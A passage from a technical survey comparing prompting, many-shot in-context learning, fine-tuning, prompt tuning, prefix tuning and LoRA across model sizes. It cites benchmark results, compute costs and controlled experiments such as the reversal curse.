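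On questions like the examples, the two methods did about equally well. The largest prompted model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. On HANS, the result depended on model size. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average score minus that of the prompted model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Weights | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
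| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Both methods failed on HANS with small models. Fine-tuning began to work at 6.7 billion weights and prompting only at 30 billion, where the difference between them disappeared. The prompted 30-billion-weight model scored 7 to 11 points higher than the two smallest fine-tuned models, and the earlier studies based their conclusion on roughly this kind of comparison.

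Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting on the 30-billion-weight model, both on familiar questions and on HANS, but the table does not support this conclusion for HANS. Scores on HANS can swing widely during training, so the result depends on which version of the fine-tuned model the researchers keep. For the table, they kept the version that did best on questions like the examples. Fine-tuning looked better when they kept the version that did best on HANS itself. They found that 50 labelled HANS questions were enough to pick out a good version, but that is three times as many labelled examples as the models had trained on, and the prompted models did not get the benefit of these extra examples.

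Results were similar with Pythia, another family of models. When both methods used examples from RTE and were tested on HANS, fine-tuning beat prompting by 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and by 6 points at 12 billion. Neither method worked well on a third task, recognizing paraphrases, where only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned OPT models did better than always giving the more common answer.

The larger fine-tuned models improved further when given more than 16 examples. The prompted models had little room for more examples, because OPT's context window is as short as GPT-3's and could not hold even 32 from RTE. Newer models have context windows long enough to hold them.

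### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, put up to 2,000 demonstrations in a prompt. They mostly used versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, including one that other researchers had adapted to read 80,000 tokens. The tasks were to sort short messages or questions into up to 151 categories, such as types of customer request to a bank. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised the adapted model's accuracy by an average of 37 points.

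| Data set | Categories | Best score, 4,096-token window | Best score, 80,000-token window | Demonstrations needed for 95% of that best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC, detailed | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 1,000 |

Tasks with more categories generally benefited from more demonstrations. A prompt with ten examples can cover at most ten of the 77 categories in Banking-77, so a score from so few examples badly understates what the model can do on such a task.

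Long prompts were also less sensitive to the order and choice of demonstrations. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. With one demonstration on Banking-77, picking the example that shared the most words with the new message scored 51.5 points higher than picking one at random. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage was 4.9 points. However, grouping 1,169 demonstrations by category lowered one model's score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points.

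Bertsch and colleagues think that the model mainly looks up relevant demonstrations rather than working out a general rule from all of them. They tested this by restricting attention, the step in which a network draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one. Each demonstration could draw only on a limited number of nearby ones and those at the start of the prompt, while the new message could still draw on all of them. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of the accuracy reached without the restriction. If the model does look up examples, adding demonstrations should help until the prompt covers most kinds of message, and help little after that.

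With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA fine-tuning on the same data. On most of the data sets, LoRA did not match prompting even when trained on more examples than the context window could hold. Fine-tuning all the weights on several thousand examples gave the highest scores on most data sets. On Clinic-150, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning beat prompting with an equal number of examples.

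Bertsch and colleagues kept whichever version of each fine-tuned model scored best on the test questions, which favours fine-tuning. But they chose the training settings on one data set and reused them on the others, where different settings might have improved the fine-tuned models' scores. Each test had only 250 questions, so a score near 88% has a standard error of about 2 points, and small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

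Bertsch and colleagues note that *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, which Agarwal, Singh and others published at about the same time, also found gains over few-shot prompts. That study used Google's Gemini 1.5 and covered text generation as well as classification.

Stronger models seem to need fewer demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the gain came from the models learning the category names. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by 1.8%.

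Other studies have found that too many demonstrations can do harm. The number at which this starts varies widely:

- On algebra problems, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 models levelled off at around 10 examples and mostly got worse beyond 50.
- In *AdapShot* (2026), an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 76% on a science quiz with 256 examples and 73% with 512.
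- *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, even in larger models. Three examples in the prompt did as well there as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) used more demonstrations on Banking-77 than any of these studies. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 improved until it had 50 to 70 demonstrations per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 did better with short prompts but got worse with the longest ones. Prompt length may have caused this decline, since 5,390 demonstrations come to about 148,000 tokens at the 27 tokens per example that Bertsch and colleagues report, which is around the limit of what these models can read.

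There are at least two explanations for why adding examples stops helping. Upasani and colleagues suggest that, once the examples have made the task clear, further ones mostly repeat the same information. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, argue that extra examples draw the model's attention away from the question. Both would explain a plateau, but only the second would explain a decline in performance.

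The kind of task also matters. Upasani and colleagues found that extra demonstrations helped the larger model extract information from documents but improved its translations only slightly. This fits GPT-3's results on translation from Romanian, where the first example produced nearly all of the gain.

### Training a model to use its demonstrations

A developer can also fine-tune a model on prompts that already contain demonstrations. Researchers call this in-context fine-tuning. Instead of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, it raises

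$$\log p_\theta(y \mid C, x),$$

where $C$ is a set of other labelled examples. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* had already tried this in 2020 on medium-sized models, adding one random example of each possible answer to the input at every training step.

Further training on prompts with many demonstrations can improve a model's use of long prompts. After such training, the model in *MachineLearningLM* improved its accuracy by more than 15% between 8 and 512 demonstrations, several times the gain of GPT-5-mini. Extra examples may therefore still hold useful information when ordinary models gain little from them.

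Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, examined how fine-tuning affects a model's use of new examples. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a translation model and a customer later corrects one of the model's translations. The company could put the correction in the prompt whenever a similar sentence comes up, without retraining the model. This works only if the fine-tuned model still uses examples in its prompt.

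In one study, four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights were fine-tuned to translate from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. When the prompt contained a sentence very similar to the one being translated, along with its correct translation, the models did worse after ordinary fine-tuning than before it. So fine-tuning had weakened their existing ability to use such an example.

In-context fine-tuning didn't necessarily prevent this. When the demonstrations in training were random, they were rarely useful, and the models learned to ignore them. Their translations were about equally good however similar the best example was, and with a very similar one they did worse than models with ordinary fine-tuning. When the demonstrations were always the most similar ones, the models relied on the prompt too much, did badly when it contained nothing relevant, and were more likely to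 copy.

Malu and colleagues got the best overall results by training on a mix of prompts, some with random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the question with the right answer. Models trained this way were competitive whether or not the prompt contained a close match, and the approach also worked for turning questions into database queries.

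### The cost of a thousand demonstrations

If a developer has 1,000 examples of 50 tokens each, putting them in the prompt adds 50,000 tokens to every query. Fine-tuning with three passes over them processes 150,000 tokens in total, regardless of the number of queries.

A training token costs more than a prompt token because the program must also work out how to change the weights. By a common estimate that Liu and colleagues use, a model with $N$ weights performs about $2N$ operations per token when it runs and $6N$ when it trains. The two routes then cost

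$$\text{prompting: } 50{,}000 \times 2N = 100{,}000N \text{ per query},$$

$$\text{fine-tuning: } 150{,}000 \times 6N = 900{,}000N \text{ once}.$$

The savings from fine-tuning instead of prompting offset the training after nine queries, or after 135 if the developer has to try 15 combinations of training settings to find a good one.

The network's computations for the demonstrations don't depend on the query that follows, so a program can process the demonstrations once, using $100{,}000N$ of compute, and cache the results. Prompting then initially takes one-ninth as much compute as fine-tuning.

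The stored demonstrations still add to the cost of each query, because every new token has to attend to all of them. Take a model with GPT-3's dimensions, 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, and imagine that it could read a prompt this long. Attending to 50,000 stored tokens takes roughly

$$4 \times 96 \times 12{,}288 \times 50{,}000 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{11}$$

operations for each new token, on top of the usual $2N = 3.5 \times 10^{11}$. A query and its answer therefore cost about two-thirds more than they would on a fine-tuned model. If they come to 100 tokens together, fine-tuning now needs roughly 6,000 queries to pay for itself, not nine.

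The stored results also take up about 470 gigabytes of memory in this example, at the 32-bit precision that Liu and colleagues assume. Many newer models store much less per token.

Caching works only if every query uses the same demonstrations, so the developer can't pick the most relevant ones for each query. With the longest prompts that Bertsch and colleagues tested, using one random set for all queries never lowered accuracy by more than 5 points.

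Liu and colleagues reported that T-Few used over 1,000 times less computation per prediction than GPT-3 with few-shot prompts. A factor of 40 came from processing the demonstrations again for every query, which caching would avoid. The remaining factor of 32 came from the models, because GPT-3 has 16 times as many weights as T0, and T0 sends each token through only half of its weights.

### Equal data, models and tuning effort

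Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tried to remove the advantage that fine-tuning often gets from extra labelled data for choosing its settings. They took the examples one at a time, testing the model on each before training on it, and used the average test score to choose the settings, so they needed no examples from outside the training set. They tried 15 combinations of learning rate and number of passes. For prompting, they tried several numbers of demonstrations and reported the best result.

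They used three sizes of Gemma 2 on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022, and on 11 more ordinary language tasks. They also fine-tuned the models on prompts with demonstrations and then tested them with demonstrations, a condition labelled "both" in the table.

| Tasks | Labelled examples | Weights | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
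| Big-Bench Hard | 30 | 2 billion | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| | | 9 billion | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| | | 27 billion | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| Big-Bench Hard | usually 150 | 2 billion | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| | | 9 billion | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| | | 27 billion | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |
| 11 language tasks | 50 to 100 | 2 billion | 74.9% | 77.7% | 84.3% |
| | | 9 billion | 82.1% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
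| | | 27 billion | 82.5% | 82.6% | 86.4% |

On the ordinary tasks, the two larger models did about equally well with prompting and fine-tuning. On the harder tasks, prompting was ahead with 30 examples, by 10 points for the smallest model and 2 for the largest, but fine-tuning led by 8 to 13 points with about 150. The additional examples improved fine-tuning by 10 to 23 points and did not improve prompting.

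When the data, model and tuning of settings are equal, the clearest remaining difference between prompting and fine-tuning is that fine-tuning makes better use of a hundred or more examples of an unfamiliar task. This doesn't hold in general, since the Llama models that Bertsch and colleagues tested kept improving with hundreds of demonstrations, on tasks suited to finding a similar message and reusing its label. Many Big-Bench Hard tasks, such as completing a sequence of brackets, require a procedure, which finding a similar example doesn't supply.

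This tuning did not cover the wording of the prompts. Bornschein and colleagues generally gave the models examples without instructions, and used questions and final answers for both training and prompting. A prompt that explained each task and asked for written reasoning might have done much better, as chain-of-thought prompting did on arithmetic. The experiment therefore compares fine-tuning with adding demonstrations, not with the best prompt that a search could find using the same 150 examples.

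Fine-tuning on prompts with demonstrations beat both of the other methods at every size. With about 150 examples, it brought the 9-billion-weight model to 78.7% on Big-Bench Hard. That was higher than the 27-billion-weight model scored with either method alone, and higher than the 76.6% scored by a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of the gain may come from the training procedure, which trains the model on every answer in the prompt and so covers more answers at each step. The training demonstrations were chosen at random, which caused the translation models of Malu and colleagues to ignore close matches, so a better selection might raise these scores further.

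## Scaling experiments with learned input vectors

A written prompt consists of ordinary tokens, so a search for a better one has to choose among discrete tokens. Prompt tuning trains the input vectors directly, with the same labelled data and the same kind of gradient as fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues found that it matched full fine-tuning once the model was large enough, which suggested that scale might remove the need to change a model's weights. Later results on other tasks and models only partly support this.

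### How prompt tuning works

Take the film reviews again, with the 11-billion-weight T5 as the frozen model. Its input layer represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Prompt tuning then goes as follows:

1. Create $k$ new vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They can start as random numbers, or as copies of the vectors for common words or for the possible answers.
2. Look up the vector for each token of a review and put the $k$ new vectors in front of them.
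3. Run the frozen network on this longer sequence and compute the penalty on the correct verdict.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change to each number in the new vectors would alter the penalty. This calculation uses all the weights but changes none of them.
5. Shift the new vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeat with more reviews.

If $P$ stands for the new vectors and $X$ for the vectors of a review, the aim is

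$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_P \sum_{(X, y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid [P; X]),$$

with $\theta$ fixed throughout. Five vectors therefore make 20,480 trained numbers, and the 100 that Lester and colleagues used by default make 409,600, or about 0.004% of the model's size.

One such vector can carry far more information than a token. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys less than 16 bits, while a vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers. A successful soft prompt therefore shows that the frozen model can do a task, but not that any written prompt would get it to do so.

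### Results on five sizes of T5

Lester and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks on five sizes of T5. The table gives average development-set scores as reported in *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021). The last two columns show results for SPoT's own method, which first trains on other tasks.

| T5 weights | Prompt tuning | Fine-tuning | SPoT | Fine-tuning with SPoT's extra tasks |
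|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 59.8 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| 220 million | 63.1 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 79.2 |
| 770 million | 74.5 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 billion | 79.2 | 83.1 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| 11 billion | 88.8 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.1 |

Fine-tuning scored 3 points higher than prompt tuning on the smallest model, 11 points higher on the next and 1 point higher on the largest. In a separate experiment, Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts per task for the largest model, and these averaged 90.5, no lower than fine-tuning.

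The largest model was also the easiest to steer, doing well with a single trained vector while most of the smaller ones needed more. Using more than 20 vectors brought only marginal gains at every model size. The vectors' starting values made a large difference to small models but none to the largest.

On WiC, where few-shot GPT-3 did no better than chance, the soft prompts for the largest T5 averaged 76.2%, about as good as the best fine-tuned systems of the time. A model can therefore do this task well with its weights frozen. But T5 processes its input in both directions, so the result doesn't rule out Brown and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-3 failed because it processes text only from left to right.

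Soft prompts sometimes worked better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. Lester and colleagues trained with both methods on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six other sets of questions. On questions from school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 for word overlap with the right answers, and fine-tuning scored 54.3. On the other five sets the two methods were within 2 points of each other, and fine-tuning scored higher on two of them. Lester and colleagues suggest that a method that can't change the model's general knowledge of language is less likely to pick up accidental patterns, but a large difference on only one of six sets is weak evidence for that.

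### The comparison with few-shot GPT-3

With prompt tuning, the 770-million-weight T5 narrowly beat few-shot GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger. T5 averaged 74.5 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and GPT-3 scored 73.2 on the same development sets.

More importantly, the two models got very different amounts of data. GPT-3's prompts contained 32 demonstrations, while the soft prompts were trained on the full training sets, about 146,000 examples over the eight tasks, including 101,000 from ReCoRD, a reading test. The result is good evidence that a soft prompt can make use of a data set too large for a context window, but poor evidence that trained vectors work better than written prompts when both have the same examples.

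Lester and colleagues also tried GPT-3's written prompts on T5, which scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. The improvement with learned vectors therefore can't be explained by T5 being easier to prompt. But they did not use the 146,000 examples to search for better written prompts, so it is unknown how much of the improvement required vectors instead of words.

### The training that came before freezing

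Before freezing the T5 models, Lester and colleagues trained them further to make them easier to steer. Google had originally trained T5 to fill in gaps in a text, with special markers showing where the gaps were, and every target output began with a marker. Lester and colleagues expected that a prompt could not easily override the model's tendency to start with a marker, so they trained all the weights to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, 10% of the number used in the original training.

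Without this stage, the three middle-sized models did worse than the smallest. On many tasks they scored 0% because they never learned to produce a valid answer, and instead copied part of the input or wrote nothing. This happened in all three runs, so chance doesn't explain it. Full fine-tuning easily overcomes the same behavior.

The largest model did well even without the extra training, so it didn't need this step to come close to fine-tuning. The extra training was also general, so one adapted model could serve every task. Still, size alone doesn't determine how well a frozen model can be steered, because an input that steers one model can fail on another of the same size that was trained differently.

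### Soft prompts that start from other tasks

SPoT, short for Soft Prompt Transfer, trains one soft prompt on a mixture of tasks and uses it as the starting point for each new task. The best mixture was GLUE, an older collection of eight language tests. Vu and colleagues report that SPoT matches or beats fine-tuning at every model size. In the table, it is half a point behind at 220 million weights and matches or beats fine-tuning at the other sizes.

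However, SPoT had more labelled data than the fine-tuning it matched. Two of the GLUE tasks alone have over 750,000 examples between them. When Vu and colleagues equalised the data by fine-tuning the models on GLUE first, the two methods were level at 60 million weights. Fine-tuning led by 6 points at 220 million and 2 at 770 million, and SPoT led by about 1 point at the two largest sizes.

SPoT outperformed ordinary prompt tuning partly because Vu and colleagues trained for 262,144 steps instead of 30,000. On the 220-million-weight model, the longer training alone raised the score from 63.1 to 66.6, and starting from the GLUE prompt raised it to 73.2. The choice of earlier tasks also mattered. One of the 14 options, a mixture of common-sense tests, lowered the score to 64.0, below the 66.6 reached without any earlier tasks.

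These 10-point gains came without changing the weights, so the 220-million-weight model could do much better than the original soft prompts had shown. Gradient training is a much more powerful way to search for prompts than trying out wordings, but it can also stop well short of the best one.

On SuperGLUE's official test, whose answers are hidden, the largest model with SPoT scored 89.2. Google's fine-tuned T5 had scored 89.3.

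### Trained vectors at every layer

Prefix tuning came slightly before prompt tuning. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) observed that the right context can steer a model without changing its weights. For example, a model is much more likely to produce "Obama" after "Barack". They found that written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" failed with GPT-2, so they used gradients to search for a context instead. Training vectors at the input layer is more flexible than choosing words, and training them at every layer is more flexible still.

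With a written prompt or an input-layer soft prompt, the network computes the intermediate results at the prompt's positions. Prefix tuning replaces those results with trained numbers, so it can put the network into states that no input would produce. If prefix tuning succeeds at a task, the original weights are good enough for that task, but there may be no input that produces the same behaviour.

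Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on GPT-2 by having it turn tables of facts into sentences. Prefix tuning did about as well as fine-tuning while training 0.1% as many parameters. When another model summarized news articles, prefix tuning scored 35.1 for overlap with human-written summaries, and fine-tuning scored 37.3. Training 2% as many parameters as fine-tuning narrowed the gap to about 1 point.

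Prefix tuning also did better than fine-tuning on topics missing from the training data, but this advantage doesn't depend on leaving the weights unchanged. Hu and colleagues list scores for the 355-million-weight GPT-2 on WebNLG, one of the table-to-text data sets. On unfamiliar topics, fine-tuning scored 27.7, prefix tuning 45.6 and LoRA, which changes the weights, 46.7. The more likely cause is that prefix tuning and LoRA both train very few numbers. On the next larger GPT-2, fine-tuning scored 43.1 and most of the difference disappeared.

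*P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applied vectors at every layer to tasks that require judging each word of a text. On SQuAD, which requires marking the answer in a passage, the 355-million-weight RoBERTa had a word-overlap score of 12.0 with input-layer vectors, 94.4 with vectors at every layer and 94.6 with fine-tuning. On a 10-billion-weight model, input-layer vectors caught up on simple classification tasks, but the largest model tested on the word-by-word tasks had 750 million weights.

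Lester and colleagues' soft prompts for T5 scored 94.8 on the same data set, so 12.0 is not a general limit of input-layer vectors. T5 wrote out its answers, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a new output layer to mark them in the passage. Their method therefore changes slightly more than a prompt does, though on four classification tasks the new output layer scored less than 2 points higher than predicting words in the usual way.

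### Soft prompts, prefix tuning and LoRA on GPT-3

If scale closes the gap, the gap should disappear on GPT-3, which has 16 times as many weights as the largest T5. Hu and colleagues tested this in their LoRA paper, using MNLI, WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries) and SAMSum (summarizing conversations).

| Method | Trained numbers | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
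| Prompt tuning | 3.2 million | 63.1% | 88.6% | 48.3 |
| Prefix tuning | 20.2 million | 70.1% | 89.5% | 50.8 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4% | 91.7% | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0% | 91.6% | 53.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8% | 89.5% | 52.0 |

On MNLI, prompt tuning came within a point of full fine-tuning, much as on SuperGLUE, but on WikiSQL it was nearly 11 points behind. Both tasks where it fell well behind require GPT-3 to write something longer than a label, and SuperGLUE has almost no tasks like that. The scaling result for T5 may therefore hold for choosing between a few answers but not for longer output.

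Adding more learned input vectors did not reliably improve GPT-3's accuracy. On WikiSQL, accuracy rose from 55.9% with 40 vectors to 63.1% with 264, then fell back to 55.9% with 520. Hu and colleagues suspect that many artificial vectors make the input too unlike the training text. LoRA's accuracy stayed almost level as they increased its number of trainable parameters.

Longer training might have helped. Hu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method but went through the data only twice, about 6,000 steps on MNLI, while Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000. Vu and colleagues gained from training even longer, so 63.1% is best read as a lower bound.

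Prompt tuning did worst when labelled data was scarce. With 100 examples from MNLI it reached 37.6%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 40.6% for GPT-3 with six written demonstrations and 63.8% for LoRA. With 1,000 examples it reached 75.2%, still about 10 points behind LoRA. Prefix tuning scored 48.3% with 100 examples and 82.5% with 1,000. When 40 vectors were trained on all 393,000 examples, the same frozen model reached 84.9%, so good vectors evidently exist, but 100 examples are too few to find them. Li and Liang had found the opposite on GPT-2, where prefix tuning beat fine-tuning on small data sets, so the result depends on the model or the task.

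### Adding trained networks around a frozen model

Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022) at the Israeli company AI21 Labs argued that frozen models could do much more than prompt tuning had shown. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*, they tested three more elaborate methods on the company's J1 models.

The first method gives every input its own soft prompt. A small network turns each input into 400 vectors for the frozen model, which has 7 billion weights. Levine and colleagues trained this network on 55 data sets at once, the same collection that other researchers had used to fine-tune T0++, an 11-billion-weight version of T5. The frozen model averaged 61.9 and T0++ averaged 61.6. An ordinary soft prompt, shared by all the tasks, did clearly worse than either. Results varied widely by task, with the frozen model leading T0++ by 7 points on judging sentiment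 and trailing it by 4 on summarizing.

The second method answers factual questions using Wikipedia. A search retrieves 100 passages, a small trained network ranks them, and the frozen model reads as many of the best ones as fit in its context window. The 17-billion-weight J1 got 51.6% of answers exactly right on a set of real search queries, and a fine-tuned T5 that read all 100 passages got 51.4%. That T5 had 770 million weights, so the frozen model needed more than 20 times as many to match it. Levine and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a huge model to read 100 passages would be too expensive anyway.

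The third method runs the frozen model twice. On the same questions without Wikipedia, the 7-billion-weight model scored 21.6% with an ordinary soft prompt. It scored 23.4% when one soft prompt made it propose 16 answers and a second made it choose among them. Replacing the written answers with a trained network that linked the two runs raised the score to 26.0%. Like chain-of-thought prompting, a second run adds computation, and here it recovered answers that one run had missed.

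These results are good evidence that a plain soft prompt can perform poorly on a task even when the model's frozen weights are adequate for it. They are weaker evidence about how far input alone can steer a model, because the network that generates the soft prompts has 25 million trained weights and uses a 110-million-weight language model to process each input, so it may do some of the task. The comparison with T0++ also involves different base models trained on different amounts of text.

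### Newer models and the move to LoRA

Soft prompts scored far below LoRA in recent tests, but the scores are weaker evidence about frozen models than they seem. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) compared seven parameter-efficient training methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 27 data sets. LoRA averaged 80.1, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix tuning 45.9. The scores for each data set imply that the model averaged about 57 without training, so prompt tuning and prefix tuning both lowered its average score.

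The most likely explanation for prompt tuning's results is that training hardly changed the vectors. Its scores on many data sets stayed close to the untrained model's. On MNLI it scored 59.9 against the untrained model's 59.2, while LoRA reached 91.1. On film reviews it scored 91.3 against the untrained model's 92.2. Putting 100 random words in front of each question might have much the same effect. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3, but with a different training algorithm, so the two figures are hard to compare directly. Belanec and colleagues say that soft prompts would probably need separate tuning for each data set. Their experiment shows how unreliable prompt tuning is with ordinary settings, but it is weak evidence of how well the method can perform at its best.

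LoRA didn't always help either. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it lowered the score from 79.2 to 69.1, while prompt tuning lowered it to 73.6.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, looked for a deeper cause of prefix tuning's decline. They trained on one example per category and compared the results with LoRA's:

| Task | Llama 2 7B, prefix tuning | Llama 2 7B, LoRA | Qwen2.5 3B, prefix tuning | Qwen2.5 3B, LoRA |
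|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in online comments | 5.6% | 36.2% | 21.2% | 26.8% |
| Topics of encyclopedia entries | 61.3% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| BigBench reasoning tasks | 21.3% | 67.4% | 52.0% | 61.4% |

Their explanation concerns attention. Let $o$ be the result of attention for some token without a prefix. With a prefix, it becomes

$$o' = (1 - \alpha)\, o + \alpha\, v,$$

where $v$ is an average of what the prefix vectors contribute and $\alpha$ is the share of attention they receive. A long prefix makes $\alpha$ large and drowns out the question. A long input makes $\alpha$ small, so the prefix loses its influence, which is a growing problem as models write out more reasoning.

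Wang and colleagues removed this competition by adding a trained matrix's output to the attention result instead of mixing a prefix into it. Their version beat LoRA on all three tasks with both models. But they got this improvement by replacing the prefix, which acts like an input, with a new part of the network, so their method is no longer a form of prompting.

Practitioners have moved to LoRA, partly because it is more accurate and easier to train, and partly because it needs less computation in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard method and both prompt tuning and prefix tuning as niche ones. Once a developer has added LoRA's correction to the original weights, the model runs exactly as fast as before. A soft prompt of 100 vectors takes up 100 places in the context window and adds computation to every query. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large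 Models* (2026) adds that LoRA can directly adapt the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store facts, while soft prompts don't.

Soft prompts still have one practical advantage, which is that a single frozen model can process queries for many tasks in the same batch, each with its own vectors in front. A model with LoRA's correction added to its weights can serve only one task at a time. Keeping the corrections separate avoids this but slows the model down.

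Developers can also combine learned input vectors with LoRA. On WikiSQL, Hu and colleagues added 12 trained input vectors to a GPT-3 that already had a large LoRA correction, and accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.2%, higher than any method reached alone. On MNLI, the same addition made no real difference.

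## Controlled tests with invented facts and artificial languages

Even when prompting and fine-tuning are compared using the same model and examples, benchmark scores are hard to interpret because the model may have seen similar questions in pretraining. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the material. If a film director, an animal or a language exists only in the experiment's data, a model can learn about it only from that data. Researchers can put the same sentences in the prompt or train on them, and they control how the test questions differ from those sentences. This lets them measure what else a model can infer from facts it has just received.

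### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. The table shows how often the full-size GPT-3 then answered new questions correctly.

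| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question gave a description and asked for the name, all four sizes of GPT-3 tested, from 350 million weights up, assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse.

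"A is B" is shorthand for a fact that relates A to B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reverse of a fact using the inverse relation, so "Tom's mother is Mary" becomes "Mary's son is Tom". Swapping the two terms can turn a true statement into a false one. Every eagle is a bird, but not every bird is an eagle, so it is not an error for a model to reject the swapped version.

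The way language models are trained suggests a cause. If $A$ is the name and $B$ the description, the penalty for a sentence that starts with the name is

$$-\log p_\theta(A) - \log p_\theta(B \mid A).$$

The reverse question depends on $p_\theta(A \mid B)$, which does not appear in this penalty. Bayes' rule connects the two conditional probabilities, but a network doesn't apply the rule when it answers, and training here never required it to produce the name after the description. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this account with a controlled experiment. Its models had learned inverse relations, and training on both orders made their accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

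The reversal curse disappeared when the fact was in the prompt, with GPT-3 reversing between 97% and 100% of the facts at every model size. This test was much easier, however, because each prompt contained the one relevant fact and three solved examples, so the model mostly had to copy a phrase.

Berglund and colleagues also trained a soft prompt for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on 30 wordings of a single fact. The frozen model could then complete the fact in the trained order but showed no sign of connecting the description to the name, so leaving the weights alone does not prevent the reversal curse. The model seems to need the fact as text it can look back at. A written prompt contains both the name and the description, so the model can start from either, whereas a trained vector, like a trained weight, has only been adjusted to make one follow the other. However, the experiment covered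 only one fact on one small model and did not test this explanation.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with prompting more fully. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a data set or put the data set in its prompt, all at once where possible. A program then compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers.

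| Data set | Contents | Score from guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious celebrities | 3,600 sentences from Berglund and colleagues' data | 25% | Near 100% with the data in the prompt, near 0% after fine-tuning |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", ten times each | 50% | Prompting ahead, by a smaller margin |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | 17% | Prompting well ahead, fine-tuning above guessing |
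| Nonsense hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | Not given | Prompting moderately ahead overall |

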